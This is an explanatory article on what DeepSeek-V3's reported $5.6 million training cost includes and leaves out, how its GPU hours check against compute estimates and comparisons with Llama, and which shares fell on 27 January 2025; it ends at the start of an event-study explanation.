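# Market and political reactions to DeepSeek-V3's disclosed training cost

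## What did DeepSeek publish, and what does the $5.6 million count?

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, released a large language model called V3 in December 2024. The accompanying *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the training cost in a table as 2.788 million hours of graphics chip time, worth $5.576 million at an assumed rental price. A month later the company released a second model, R1, and a free chatbot that became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value. The $5.6 million figure later featured in arguments about American export controls and a race between the United States and China.

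The $5.6 million is DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of renting the chips for one training run of V3, and its report lists some of the costs this leaves out. People making those arguments often treated the number as the price of building a leading AI model from scratch, which DeepSeek had not claimed.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015, owned and funded it. Liang was already buying Nvidia processors in large numbers by 2021, and reportedly had 10,000 A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China.

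DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024, when much of the Western AI field was on holiday, according to *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* in the newsletter Interconnects. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out long working before it answers, and DeepSeek made it by training V3 further. The two share an architecture, and the research institute Epoch AI describes V3 as the first phase of R1's training. Both have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The cost table is for V3, though R1 received most of the public attention.

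### How a training run adds up

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. Post-training then uses example answers and rewards for good outputs to turn the model into a usable assistant. The computation runs on GPUs, graphics processors that do many multiplications at once, and developers measure it in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so a hundred GPUs running for ten hours use a thousand GPU hours.

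DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers to comply with the 2022 US export controls, which restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The US barred the sale of the H800 to China as well in October 2023. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the links between H800s in the same server run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the standard H100, and that the H800 has less capacity for very high-precision arithmetic. Language models hardly need that arithmetic, which is used in scientific simulation. The slower links are the main handicap, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

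V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides most of the network into small sub-networks, the "experts". In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest scorers, and the layer combines their outputs. In V3, every token goes to one expert shared by all tokens and to 8 of 256 others. Training cost scales with the 37 billion parameters used per token. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token, so one of V3's full size would need about 18 times as much arithmetic per token. At the same speed per chip, pre-training would have taken about 48 million GPU hours instead of 2.7 million.

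### The table and the assumed price

DeepSeek divided the hours among three stages and priced each hour at $2. The first two columns of numbers below are from DeepSeek, and the last two show what the same hours would cost at other prices.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | At $2 an hour (DeepSeek's assumption) | At $1 | At $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | $2.664 million | $10.656 million |
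| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | $0.119 million | $0.476 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million | $0.005 million | $0.020 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | $2.788 million | $11.152 million |

Pre-training accounts for almost 96% of the total. In a short second stage, context extension, DeepSeek trained the model to handle documents much longer than the passages of about 4,000 tokens used for most of its training. Post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, which the whole cluster could complete in under two and a half hours.

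DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying the GPU hours it reported for training V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 per H800 hour. It trained the model on its own cluster, so there was no rental bill for that amount. The total has four significant digits because the hour count does, while the assumed price has only one. A price of $1 or $4 would halve or double the total without contradicting anything DeepSeek said about the training.

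The figure includes some hardware cost because it is based on a rental price. A firm that rents out chips has to recover what it spent on the chips, electricity and the building, so its price includes a share of the chips' purchase cost. The figure counts that share only for the weeks of the run. A developer who wants 2,048 connected, working chips in one place must normally pay for much more than eight weeks of use.

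### Do the numbers fit together?

DeepSeek also reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens, with each trillion taking 180,000 GPU hours. Multiplying the two gives 2.664 million GPU hours, the figure in the table. That is about 1,300 hours, or 54 days, for each of the 2,048 chips.

Anyone inventing a figure would make sure the numbers agreed, so the agreement is weak evidence. Slightly better evidence came in May 2025, when Zhao and colleagues published engineering measurements for a different purpose, to compare two ways of wiring the cluster's network. They measured V3 training on 2,048 chips at 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days, and each trillion takes about 180,000 GPU hours. These measurements also come from DeepSeek, so they don't independently confirm its figure.

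A stronger check needs none of DeepSeek's timekeeping. It asks how much arithmetic a model of this size requires, and whether the chips could have done it in the hours reported. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication or one addition. Training costs about six FLOP per parameter per token. Two go on the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Four go on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters after the error. In a mixture of experts only the active parameters count, as Nvidia's engineers set out in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). For V3 that makes:

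6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The pre-training hours equal about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the number of operations by that figure gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip.

Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, but both ratings assume a shortcut for skipping zeros that large training runs do not normally use. Without it, the peaks are half as high, about 989 and 1,979 trillion, so 1,979 trillion can mean either the 16-bit peak with the shortcut or the 8-bit peak without it. The same peaks apply to the H800. Epoch AI uses 989 trillion for the H800 in 16-bit arithmetic in its work on developers' computing budgets, and the hardware table in *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) lists 1,979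 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic for both chips.

DeepSeek did much of V3's heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and used more precise formats for the rest, so the proper peak for comparison lies between the two. 340 trillion is 35% of the lower peak and 17% of the higher one. Both percentages are within the 15% to 35% range that Epoch AI assumes when it estimates what other developers spent on pre-training.

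V3's pre-training would have needed at least about 460,000 GPU hours, even with the chips running constantly at their full 8-bit peak, so a reported figure of 300,000 would have been physically impossible. DeepSeek reported nearly six times the minimum.

Most of that gap comes from the usual overhead of getting thousands of chips to work together. V3's experts are spread over many machines, so every token has to travel to its experts and back in layer after layer. According to the Nvidia engineers, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time if nobody optimises it. When many commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding most of its costs, Epoch AI thought the reported hours were if anything high for such a model, and that the question was why the run had needed so many. Epoch AI estimated V3's efficiency at 23%, assuming the slower plug-in version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues describe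 the faster server version, which lowers the estimate to the 17% above and slightly strengthens Epoch AI's point.

The rule of six is an approximation that leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues put the full computation at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. With their figure, the reported hours imply a speed of 386 trillion operations per second per chip, close to the 385 trillion they measured on the cluster.

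Nvidia's engineers also trained the same architecture with their own software on 1,024 H100s and reached 368 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, V3's pre-training would take between 2.8 and 3.1 million GPU hours, depending on how the attention arithmetic is counted. The replication is imperfect, because the H100 has faster links than DeepSeek's H800 and Nvidia has an interest in making its software look good. But it does mean that engineers outside DeepSeek can come close to its reported GPU hours.

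*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) applies general scaling formulas to V3's dimensions, estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours, and calls the agreement with DeepSeek's 2.8 million remarkably good. Some of that agreement is luck, because the estimate contains two errors in opposite directions. The formulas count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, while chip ratings count them as two, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also assumes that V3 trained mostly on passages of 32,000 tokens, eight times the length DeepSeek reported, which makes it too high.

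### What outsiders can and cannot verify

Anyone can check DeepSeek-V3's parameter count against its public files. The configuration file shows 58 layers with experts, 256 routed experts in each layer, and three 2,048-by-7,168 matrices in each expert. Epoch AI multiplied these together and got 653 billion parameters, which leaves a plausible number for the rest of the 671-billion-parameter model. The same calculation with only the nine experts per layer that process each token gives about 23 billion. Attention and the other parts that process every token account for the rest of the 37 billion parameters used per token.

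Outsiders cannot verify the number of training tokens, because it cannot be read from the finished model and DeepSeek did not release its training data. Epoch AI accepted the figure of 14.8 trillion as plausible because it is in line with other models of this scale. Outsiders also have no logs of the GPU hours, so they cannot confirm that the final training run, which produced the released model, went through once from start to finish.

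The FLOP check depends on the reported token count. If V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, pre-training should have taken about 2.66 million GPU hours. The check also limits how much DeepSeek could have understated the hours. If the true figure were ten times higher, either the chips ran at 34 trillion operations per second, about 3% of even the lower peak, or DeepSeek trained on about 148 trillion tokens and reported a tenth of them. The first would mean very bad engineering from a team whose methods others have since examined and run. The second is hard to rule out from the files alone, but there is no positive evidence for it, and Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs. An error of 20 or 30% would be much harder to detect, but it would also matter much less.

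### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek wrote that the costs in its $5.6 million figure "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and leave out "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data."

In an ablation, researchers train one model with a feature and another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the results to see what difference the feature made. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* includes ablations, for instance of an added objective of predicting several tokens ahead. Each comparison takes at least two training runs, none of which produces a model for release.

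According to Zhao and colleagues, testing every idea on a full-size model would have cost too much, so the team tried each technique extensively on small models, did a little tuning at large scale, and then combined everything that had worked in a single full run. Before using 8-bit arithmetic for V3, for example, the team ran ablations on earlier DeepSeek designs of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found a relative loss of accuracy under 0.25%. The 2.788 million hours exclude all of this earlier computing, although the final run could hardly have gone so smoothly without it.

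The table also leaves out the earlier research that V3 built on. V3's attention mechanism, which reduces the memory the model needs while generating text, came from the earlier V2 model and took a team several months to develop, according to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. The table also omits salaries, failed attempts, and the cost of buying the cluster beyond the share that a rental price implies. SemiAnalysis puts DeepSeek's hardware spending over the company's history well above $500 million.

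The $5.6 million also excludes R1's training, which is easy to overlook because the figure became famous only after R1 came out. The cost table dates from December 2024 and covers only V3. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1's additional training when it released the model, so Epoch AI used the R1 paper to estimate it at about $1 million of GPU time on top of V3's pre-training. Epoch AI had to guess how many questions DeepSeek used in each training step, and warned that the guess could be too high by a factor of two.

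## What did DeepSeek-V3 cost in full, and was it unusually cheap?

Epoch AI's guess for R1's cost was more than three times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later disclosed. The company published that figure in September 2025 with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It was the first cost DeepSeek had released for R1, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

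The $294,000 is mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the better answers. DeepSeek first used it on R1-Zero, an experimental model built on V3's pre-trained base and given no worked examples to copy. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek then prepared example answers and trained R1. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 101,000 H800 hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for producing the examples and 41,000 for R1, again at $2 an hour. The hours for the two models fit the hardware it describes, since 512 chips running for 198 hours use about 101,000 GPU hours, and the same chips running for 80 hours use about 41,000.

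R1 is built on V3, so the chip time behind R1 costs about $5.87 million in all. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* both note that the $294,000 comes on top of V3's cost, although The Decoder's headline gives only the smaller number. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on older A100 chips. DeepSeek's breakdown has no separate line for fine-tuning on the example answers, but that cost is small. Epoch AI put that dataset at about 6.4 billion tokens, used twice, which would take about 2,300 GPU hours at V3's pre-training speed and cost less than $5,000.

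In January 2025 SemiAnalysis argued that DeepSeek hadn't disclosed how much computing R1 used because the figure would show that it owned more chips than people thought. The later disclosure doesn't support this, because a run on 512 chips is small. At least one other Chinese developer has reported a similar run. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a reinforcement-learning stage for MiniMax-M1 that took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $0.53 million.

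The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to train some of V3's reasoning ability during post-training. The 5,000 GPU hours listed for V3's post-training therefore leave out the cost of making that R1 model.

### The chips DeepSeek owned

Training R1 adds about 5% to the V3 figure. The figure also leaves out the much larger cost of hardware, and most of what the public knows about that hardware comes from one SemiAnalysis article, published on 31 January 2025.

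SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's spending on GPUs at $500 million or more and wrote that it "believed" the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with much less computing power than the other two. SemiAnalysis counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, so most of the rest would be H20s, and it mentioned orders for many more H20s. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, and the two firms used them for trading, serving users, research and training.

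SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of all the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. *DeepSeek*, a report from the German technology publisher heise, applies the $1.6 billion to 60,000 GPUs, presumably the 50,000 Hopper chips and the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021. That is roughly $27,000 per GPU, including its share of the server.

These numbers are hard to check. The article gives no source for the chip count and refers readers to a paid SemiAnalysis product. The dollar totals presumably depend on that count and, if so, are no more reliable. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that 50,000 Hopper chips would cost about $1 billion. But he took the count from the same reporting and warned that it might not be true. In a footnote, he also corrected interviews in which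 he had spoken of "50,000 H100's", which would be much more powerful than a mix that included tens of thousands of H20s.

Later disclosures have confirmed only part of this account. DeepSeek acknowledged using A100s, and Nvidia said that it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the restrictions took effect, as The Decoder reported. Neither statement covers the 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not legally have sold to a Chinese company. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed or corrected the total of 50,000. A company with thousands of A100s and H800s could plausibly have spent several hundred million dollars, but the exact chip count deserves much less confidence than it usually gets.

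Even if the count of 50,000 chips is right, $1.6 billion overstates V3's cost. That many chips running all year provide 438 million GPU hours, and V3's training used 0.6% of that. The $1.6 billion also covers computing for High-Flyer's trading, for answering chatbot users and for training every later DeepSeek model.

### Experiments, data and staff

A fairer total would include the chip time DeepSeek used before V3's final training run. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a US House committee that hundreds of experiments had preceded that run. He also said, incorrectly, that the V3 figure excluded post-training, but the mistake matters little because post-training accounts for only 5,000 chip-hours of the figure.

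*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from Ai2, an American non-profit laboratory, illustrates how quickly such experiments add up. It cites V3's $5.576 million as an example of reducing a model's cost to a single dollar figure. The Ai2 team instead reported elapsed time, including time spent on searches and repeated runs. To choose a learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the parameters, the team tried four values in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This used about 37,000 GPU hours for one setting in one stage of post-training, seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training. A later stage needed much less computing but took days because the cluster was unstable.

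DeepSeek has published no comparable record, so outsiders can only make estimates based on assumptions. Renting V3's 2,048-chip cluster for a full year at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $36 million. Renting all 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributes to the company would cost $175 million at the same rate. A year is generous, because DeepSeek had released V2 only seven months before V3. Some of the 10,000 chips must also have been doing other work.

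Staff costs are easier to estimate. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees and repeated an allegation that it offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. At an average salary of $100,000, a year's pay would total $15 million, nearly three times V3's disclosed training cost. At $300,000, it would total $45 million.

Nobody has published a cost for V3's data. Collecting and filtering 14.8 trillion tokens takes people and computers, but much of the raw text was free. If some of the data came from OpenAI's models, as SemiAnalysis suspected, OpenAI had paid for part of the work.

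| Cost | Rough estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's hours at an assumed $2 |
| R1-Zero and R1 | $0.3 million | DeepSeek's hours at an assumed $2 |
| Experiments and failed runs | $30 million to $170 million | One year's rental of 2,048 to 10,000 chips, minus the final run |
| Staff | $15 million to $45 million a year | Headcount from SemiAnalysis, assumed pay |
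| Data | Unknown | No published estimate |
| All GPUs the company bought | More than $500 million | SemiAnalysis, no named source |
| All servers | $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis, no named source |
| Operating the servers | $944 million | SemiAnalysis, no named source |

The last three rows shouldn't be added to the others, because they overlap with the rental prices. The remaining rows suggest that developing V3 cost between $50 million and a little over $200 million in total. This range is a rough illustration, but it is consistent with the estimates The Decoder found, which ran from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

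Including the research behind it, V3 probably cost at least ten times its published figure. Cost figures for American developers' final training runs exclude the same expenses, so whether V3 was unusually cheap depends on how the cost of its final run compares with theirs.

### V3 and Llama, run for run

The best comparison is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weights model Meta released in July 2024, because Meta disclosed both its size and its training time. Training it took 30.84 million H100 GPU hours, 11 times V3's total, according to Meta's model card as it appears in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*.

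*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts Llama's pre-training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the rule of six, so the ratio of operations is:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 11.5

The two ratios are nearly equal, so each chip did about as much useful arithmetic per second in one run as in the other, and DeepSeek's saving came from needing fewer operations. Dividing Llama's operations by its chip-seconds gives 342 trillion per second, almost exactly V3's speed.

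Nearly all of that difference comes from the number of parameters each model uses per token. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters, 10.9 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama and 14.8 trillion for V3.

DeepSeek's chips ran no faster than Meta's, but its engineering seems to have recovered speed that V3's design would otherwise have lost. V3 had to move more data between chips than Meta's model did, over slower links, and only V3 had faster 8-bit arithmetic to help make up for this. Without the engineering, V3 would have needed a similar number of operations but many more GPU hours.

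According to its paper, Meta chose a dense design for Llama 405B over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. This was a cautious choice by a company that could afford the extra computing, and V3 looks better compared with Llama 405B than it would compared with the most efficient model of the time.

V3 achieved this 11-fold saving without being a much worse model than Llama. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, DeepSeek reported 88.5% for V3 and Meta reported 88.6% for Llama. V3 scored higher on a harder version of MMLU (75.9% to 73.3%) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (59.1% to 51.1%). Each developer tested its own model, and small differences in method can change such scores by a point or two.

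### The comparison in dollars

V3's lead over Llama looks much bigger in dollars. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a Bank of Italy paper by Marco Taboga (2026), compares the V3 figure with estimates from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The AI Index put the computing cost of training at $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 (14 times the V3 figure), $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (34 times) and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B (30 times).

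For Llama, the factor of 30 can be split into two parts. Llama's training used roughly 11 times as many GPU hours as V3's, and each hour was priced about 2.75 times as high. Dividing $170 million by 30.84 million GPU hours gives about $5.50 an hour, while DeepSeek assumed $2. Neither price is wrong, but a comparison has to use the same one for both models. At $2 an hour, Llama's training would have cost $62 million, and at $5.50, V3's would have cost $15 million.

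OpenAI and Google have not published GPU hours for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so nobody can make the same correction for them. Both models are also older than V3, GPT-4 by 21 months, and the cost of reaching a given standard falls every year.

### Amodei's trend argument

That fall in costs is the basis of the best-known argument that V3 was not unusually cheap. Amodei made it in late January 2025, within days of the stock-market drop. He called V3 a more important release than R1 and praised its engineering, but argued that its cost was about what anyone following the field should have expected.

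Developers constantly find ways to get the same performance from less computing. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms reduced the amount needed by a factor of about 1.68 a year. He guesses that the factor is now about 4, because he thinks progress has sped up and the earlier estimate left out hardware and engineering efficiency. Suppose an American company spent $40 million training a model in early 2024. On that trend, an equally good model would cost $10 million a year later. Amodei judged V3 to be about a factor of 2 behind the American models, meaning that a state-of-the-art developer could have matched V3 with half the computing needed to match them. The expected cost of a model as good as V3 would therefore be $5 million, an eighth of the original, with no special breakthrough.

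He then said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in 2024, had actually cost "a few $10M's to train", but declined to give an exact figure. Sonnet had evidently cost less than 8 times as much as V3, so he concluded that V3's saving matched the trend at best and probably fell short of it.

The conclusion depends on numbers that Amodei left vague. If Sonnet cost 8 times as much as V3, it cost about $45 million. If "a few" means two, Sonnet cost $20 million, only 3.6 times as much as V3, and V3's saving was well short of the trend. If it means five, Sonnet cost $50 million, 9 times as much as V3, and the saving was greater than the trend.

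His allowance for time is also generous. By his own account, Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, so he compared V3 with American models 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall by a factor of 4 each year, they fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Expected saving | Sonnet cost at which V3 is exactly on trend |
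|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year, about a year apart, V3 behind by a factor of 2 (Amodei's version) | 8 times | $45 million |
| 4 times a year, 7 to 10 months apart, V3 behind by a factor of 2 | 4.5 to 6.3 times | $25 million to $35 million |
| 4 times a year, 7 to 10 months apart, V3 equally good | 2.2 to 3.2 times | $13 million to $18 million |
| 1.68 times a year, 7 to 10 months apart, V3 behind by a factor of 2 | 2.7 to 3.1 times | $15 million to $17 million |

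If Sonnet cost more than the amount in the last column, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts. With Amodei's rate and dates, that amount falls within the range that "a few $10M's" suggests, so V3's cost looks about normal. With the 2020 rate, V3 looks cheaper than normal, though that rate leaves out some of the ways costs fall.

Amodei heads a competitor of DeepSeek, and he was arguing for stricter chip export controls, which are easier to justify if V3 was an expected step. But he is also one of the few people who know what Sonnet cost. SemiAnalysis gave the same order of magnitude two days later, but it cited Amodei elsewhere in the article and may have been repeating him. Amodei did not say whether his figure covered anything beyond the final run, or what Anthropic paid for an hour of chip time. If it paid more than $2 an hour, the saving in computing was smaller than the dollar figures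 suggest, which would strengthen his argument.

The claim that V3 was behind by a factor of 2 has some independent support. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by about six months in software efficiency. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, a six-month lag is a factor of 2. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 also scored slightly below the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several measures, such as GPQA (59.1% to 65.0%), but higher on others. Amodei relied partly on internal Anthropic tests and thought Sonnet's lead was largest in practical programming.

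Comparing V3 with GPT-4 provides a rough test that does not depend on Anthropic's accounts. If the cost of matching GPT-4 started at the AI Index's figure of $79 million and fell by a factor of 4 a year, it would have reached about $7 million by December 2024. V3 cost $5.6 million at DeepSeek's price per GPU-hour and was clearly better than GPT-4, a later version of which scored 41.4% on GPQA in Meta's tests. That would put V3 ahead of the trend. But at the $5.50 per GPU-hour implied by the Llama estimate, V3 cost $15 million, and much of its advantage disappears.

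### The case that V3 beat the trend

Comparisons with Meta are the strongest evidence that V3 was unusual. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, an 11.5-fold saving over Llama 405B should take about 21 months, but V3 came out only five months after it. Meta's choice of a dense design explains some of this, but Epoch AI made a similar comparison with the much smaller Llama 3 70B, which used about twice as much computing as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed this to V3's newer architecture and possibly to better data.

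Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to measure how much computing individual techniques save. They used "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times as much computing an older method needs as a newer one to reach the same performance. They estimated a gain of about 11 for V3 over Llama 405B, but this is again the ratio of GPU hours, so it adds no new evidence. They warned that the chips differed, that V3 combined several new techniques, and that their method could not account for differences in training data.

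Sanderson and colleagues' estimate for mixtures of experts alone is more useful. Google's earlier Switch Transformer matched the performance of a comparable dense model about seven times faster. If that gain carried over to V3, the design would explain most of the gap with Llama, leaving a factor of about 1.6 for everything else. But the gain may not carry over so directly. They also cite a small DeepSeek model that matched a dense Llama 2 model with 40% of the computing, a gain of only 2.5 times, and they argue that mixtures of experts help most in very large training runs.

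Google had published the basic idea in the Switch Transformer years before V3. DeepSeek's achievement was to make an unusually sparse version work at a large scale on chips with slow links between them, and to publish how it did so. SemiAnalysis called the $6 million headline wrong but credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach this combination of cost and capability. It also expected costs to fall by another factor of 5 by the end of 2025.

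V3 was cheap compared with other openly documented models in 2024. Its cost was probably close to normal for the best closed models, but the only evidence for this is one vague remark from a competitor and Epoch AI's estimate of a six-month gap. Both can be true if American companies had already made similar savings without publishing them.

V3 looks less exceptional next to training runs that other developers disclosed later. The hours below come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* and Meta's model card, and the FLOP column is calculated with the rule of six.

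| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | GPU hours | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 30.84 million (H100) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 7.0 million (H100) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.788 million (H800) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus-70B (2025) | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million (H200) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
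| gpt-oss (2025) | 5 billion | undisclosed | 2.1 million (H100) | unknown |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | about 1.376 million (H100) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Training OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, took a quarter fewer GPU hours than training V3. This fits Amodei's prediction that American companies would soon reach similar costs, though OpenAI had V3's published methods available by then. Low training costs did not become universal. Apertus, a dense Swiss model released about nine months after V3, took more than twice as many GPU hours as V3 to train on roughly the same amount of text.

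## Which shares fell on 27 January 2025, and by how much?

Nvidia's shares closed at $118.42 on Monday 27 January 2025, down $24.20, or 17.0%, from Friday. Its market value (share price times number of shares) fell by about $589 billion. Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025), which uses Reuters prices, puts the loss at $592.7 billion. The two figures differ because the first is based on about 24.3 billion shares and the second on about 24.5 billion. Either loss is more than double the previous record one-day loss for a Wall Street company, which Nvidia had set in September 2024.

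The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks chip companies, fell about 9%, its worst day since March 2020. The Nasdaq 100, dominated by technology companies, fell 3.0%, and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.5%. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025), chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI together lost more than $1 trillion.

Most American shares rose that day. The Milwaukee Independent, in an Associated Press report, counts 351 risers in the S&P 500.

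| Type of company | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI chips | Marvell −19.1%, Broadcom −17.4%, Nvidia −17.0%, AMD −6.4% |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML −7% |
| Data-centre equipment and construction | Vertiv −29.9%, Astera Labs −28.1%, Comfort Systems −25.7%, Arista −22.4% |
| Power equipment | GE Vernova −21.5%, Siemens Energy −20%, Schneider Electric −9%, Legrand −7% |
| Electricity sold at market prices | Vistra −28.3%, Talen −21.6%, Constellation −20.8%, TransAlta −20.6%, Capital Power −17%, NRG −13.2% |
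| New reactor designs | NuScale −27.5%, Oklo −25.6% |
| Backers of the Stargate data-centre project | Oracle −13.8%, SoftBank −8.3% |
| Large American technology companies | Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2%, Meta +1.9%, Apple +3.2% |
| Chinese technology companies | Alibaba +2.9%, Tencent +1.4%, Xiaomi +0.7% |

### Sellers and buyers of computing power

Nvidia lost the most in dollars, but several companies fell further in percentage terms. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell almost 30%. Benzinga's *7 AI Infrastructure Stocks Plunge Over 20%, Outpace Semiconductor Rout* lists seven suppliers of equipment, construction and electricity that lost more than a fifth of their value. *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* (Gard, 2025) reports that shares in the European companies Siemens Energy, Schneider and Legrand also fell.

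Electricity companies' losses depended on how they earned their money. Good (2025) reported for S&P Global that shares in independent power producers, which sell electricity at market prices and had signed, or hoped to sign, contracts with data centres, fell the most. Hansen and Alpert (2025) noted in *AI Stock Rout* that the mostly regulated utilities Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power ended the day higher.

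The large technology companies that buy this equipment and power did much better. Meta had said the previous Friday that it would invest up to $65 billion that year, and its shares rose on Monday. But Entergy, a utility that was planning gas plants to supply a Meta data centre in Louisiana, fell 4.5%.

This pattern fits a fear that AI would need less computing power than investors had assumed, which would reduce revenue for companies that sell computing and save money for those that buy it. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta should have been among the biggest losers, and shares in a Texas power producer should hardly have moved, if investors had mainly feared that DeepSeek would take customers from American AI developers. The evidence on developers is incomplete, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares.

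Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon belong on both sides because they buy huge numbers of chips but also rent out cloud computing, and Alphabet designs AI chips too. Their mixed results are consistent with the two effects partly cancelling out. Oracle also buys chips, but its shares had jumped the week before on news that it had joined Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Part of its 13.8% fall reversed that gain.

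That points to another explanation, that investors sold whatever had risen most. Vistra had gained 257% in 2024 and Vertiv 136%. AMD also sells AI chips, but its shares had fallen during 2024, and it lost much less than Nvidia or Broadcom. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reports that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, was the best performer in the S&P 500 in 2024, with a gain of 340%. Yet it fell only 4.4%, according to NBC Connecticut. Palantir is only one company, but its small loss suggests that a large earlier gain was not enough to cause a crash. The heaviest losers had both risen a lot and depended on spending on data centres.

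### How an event study works

These are raw price changes, and some of each change might have happened anyway because the whole market moved. Economists try to remove that part with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, use this to predict its return on the day of the event, and subtract the prediction from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

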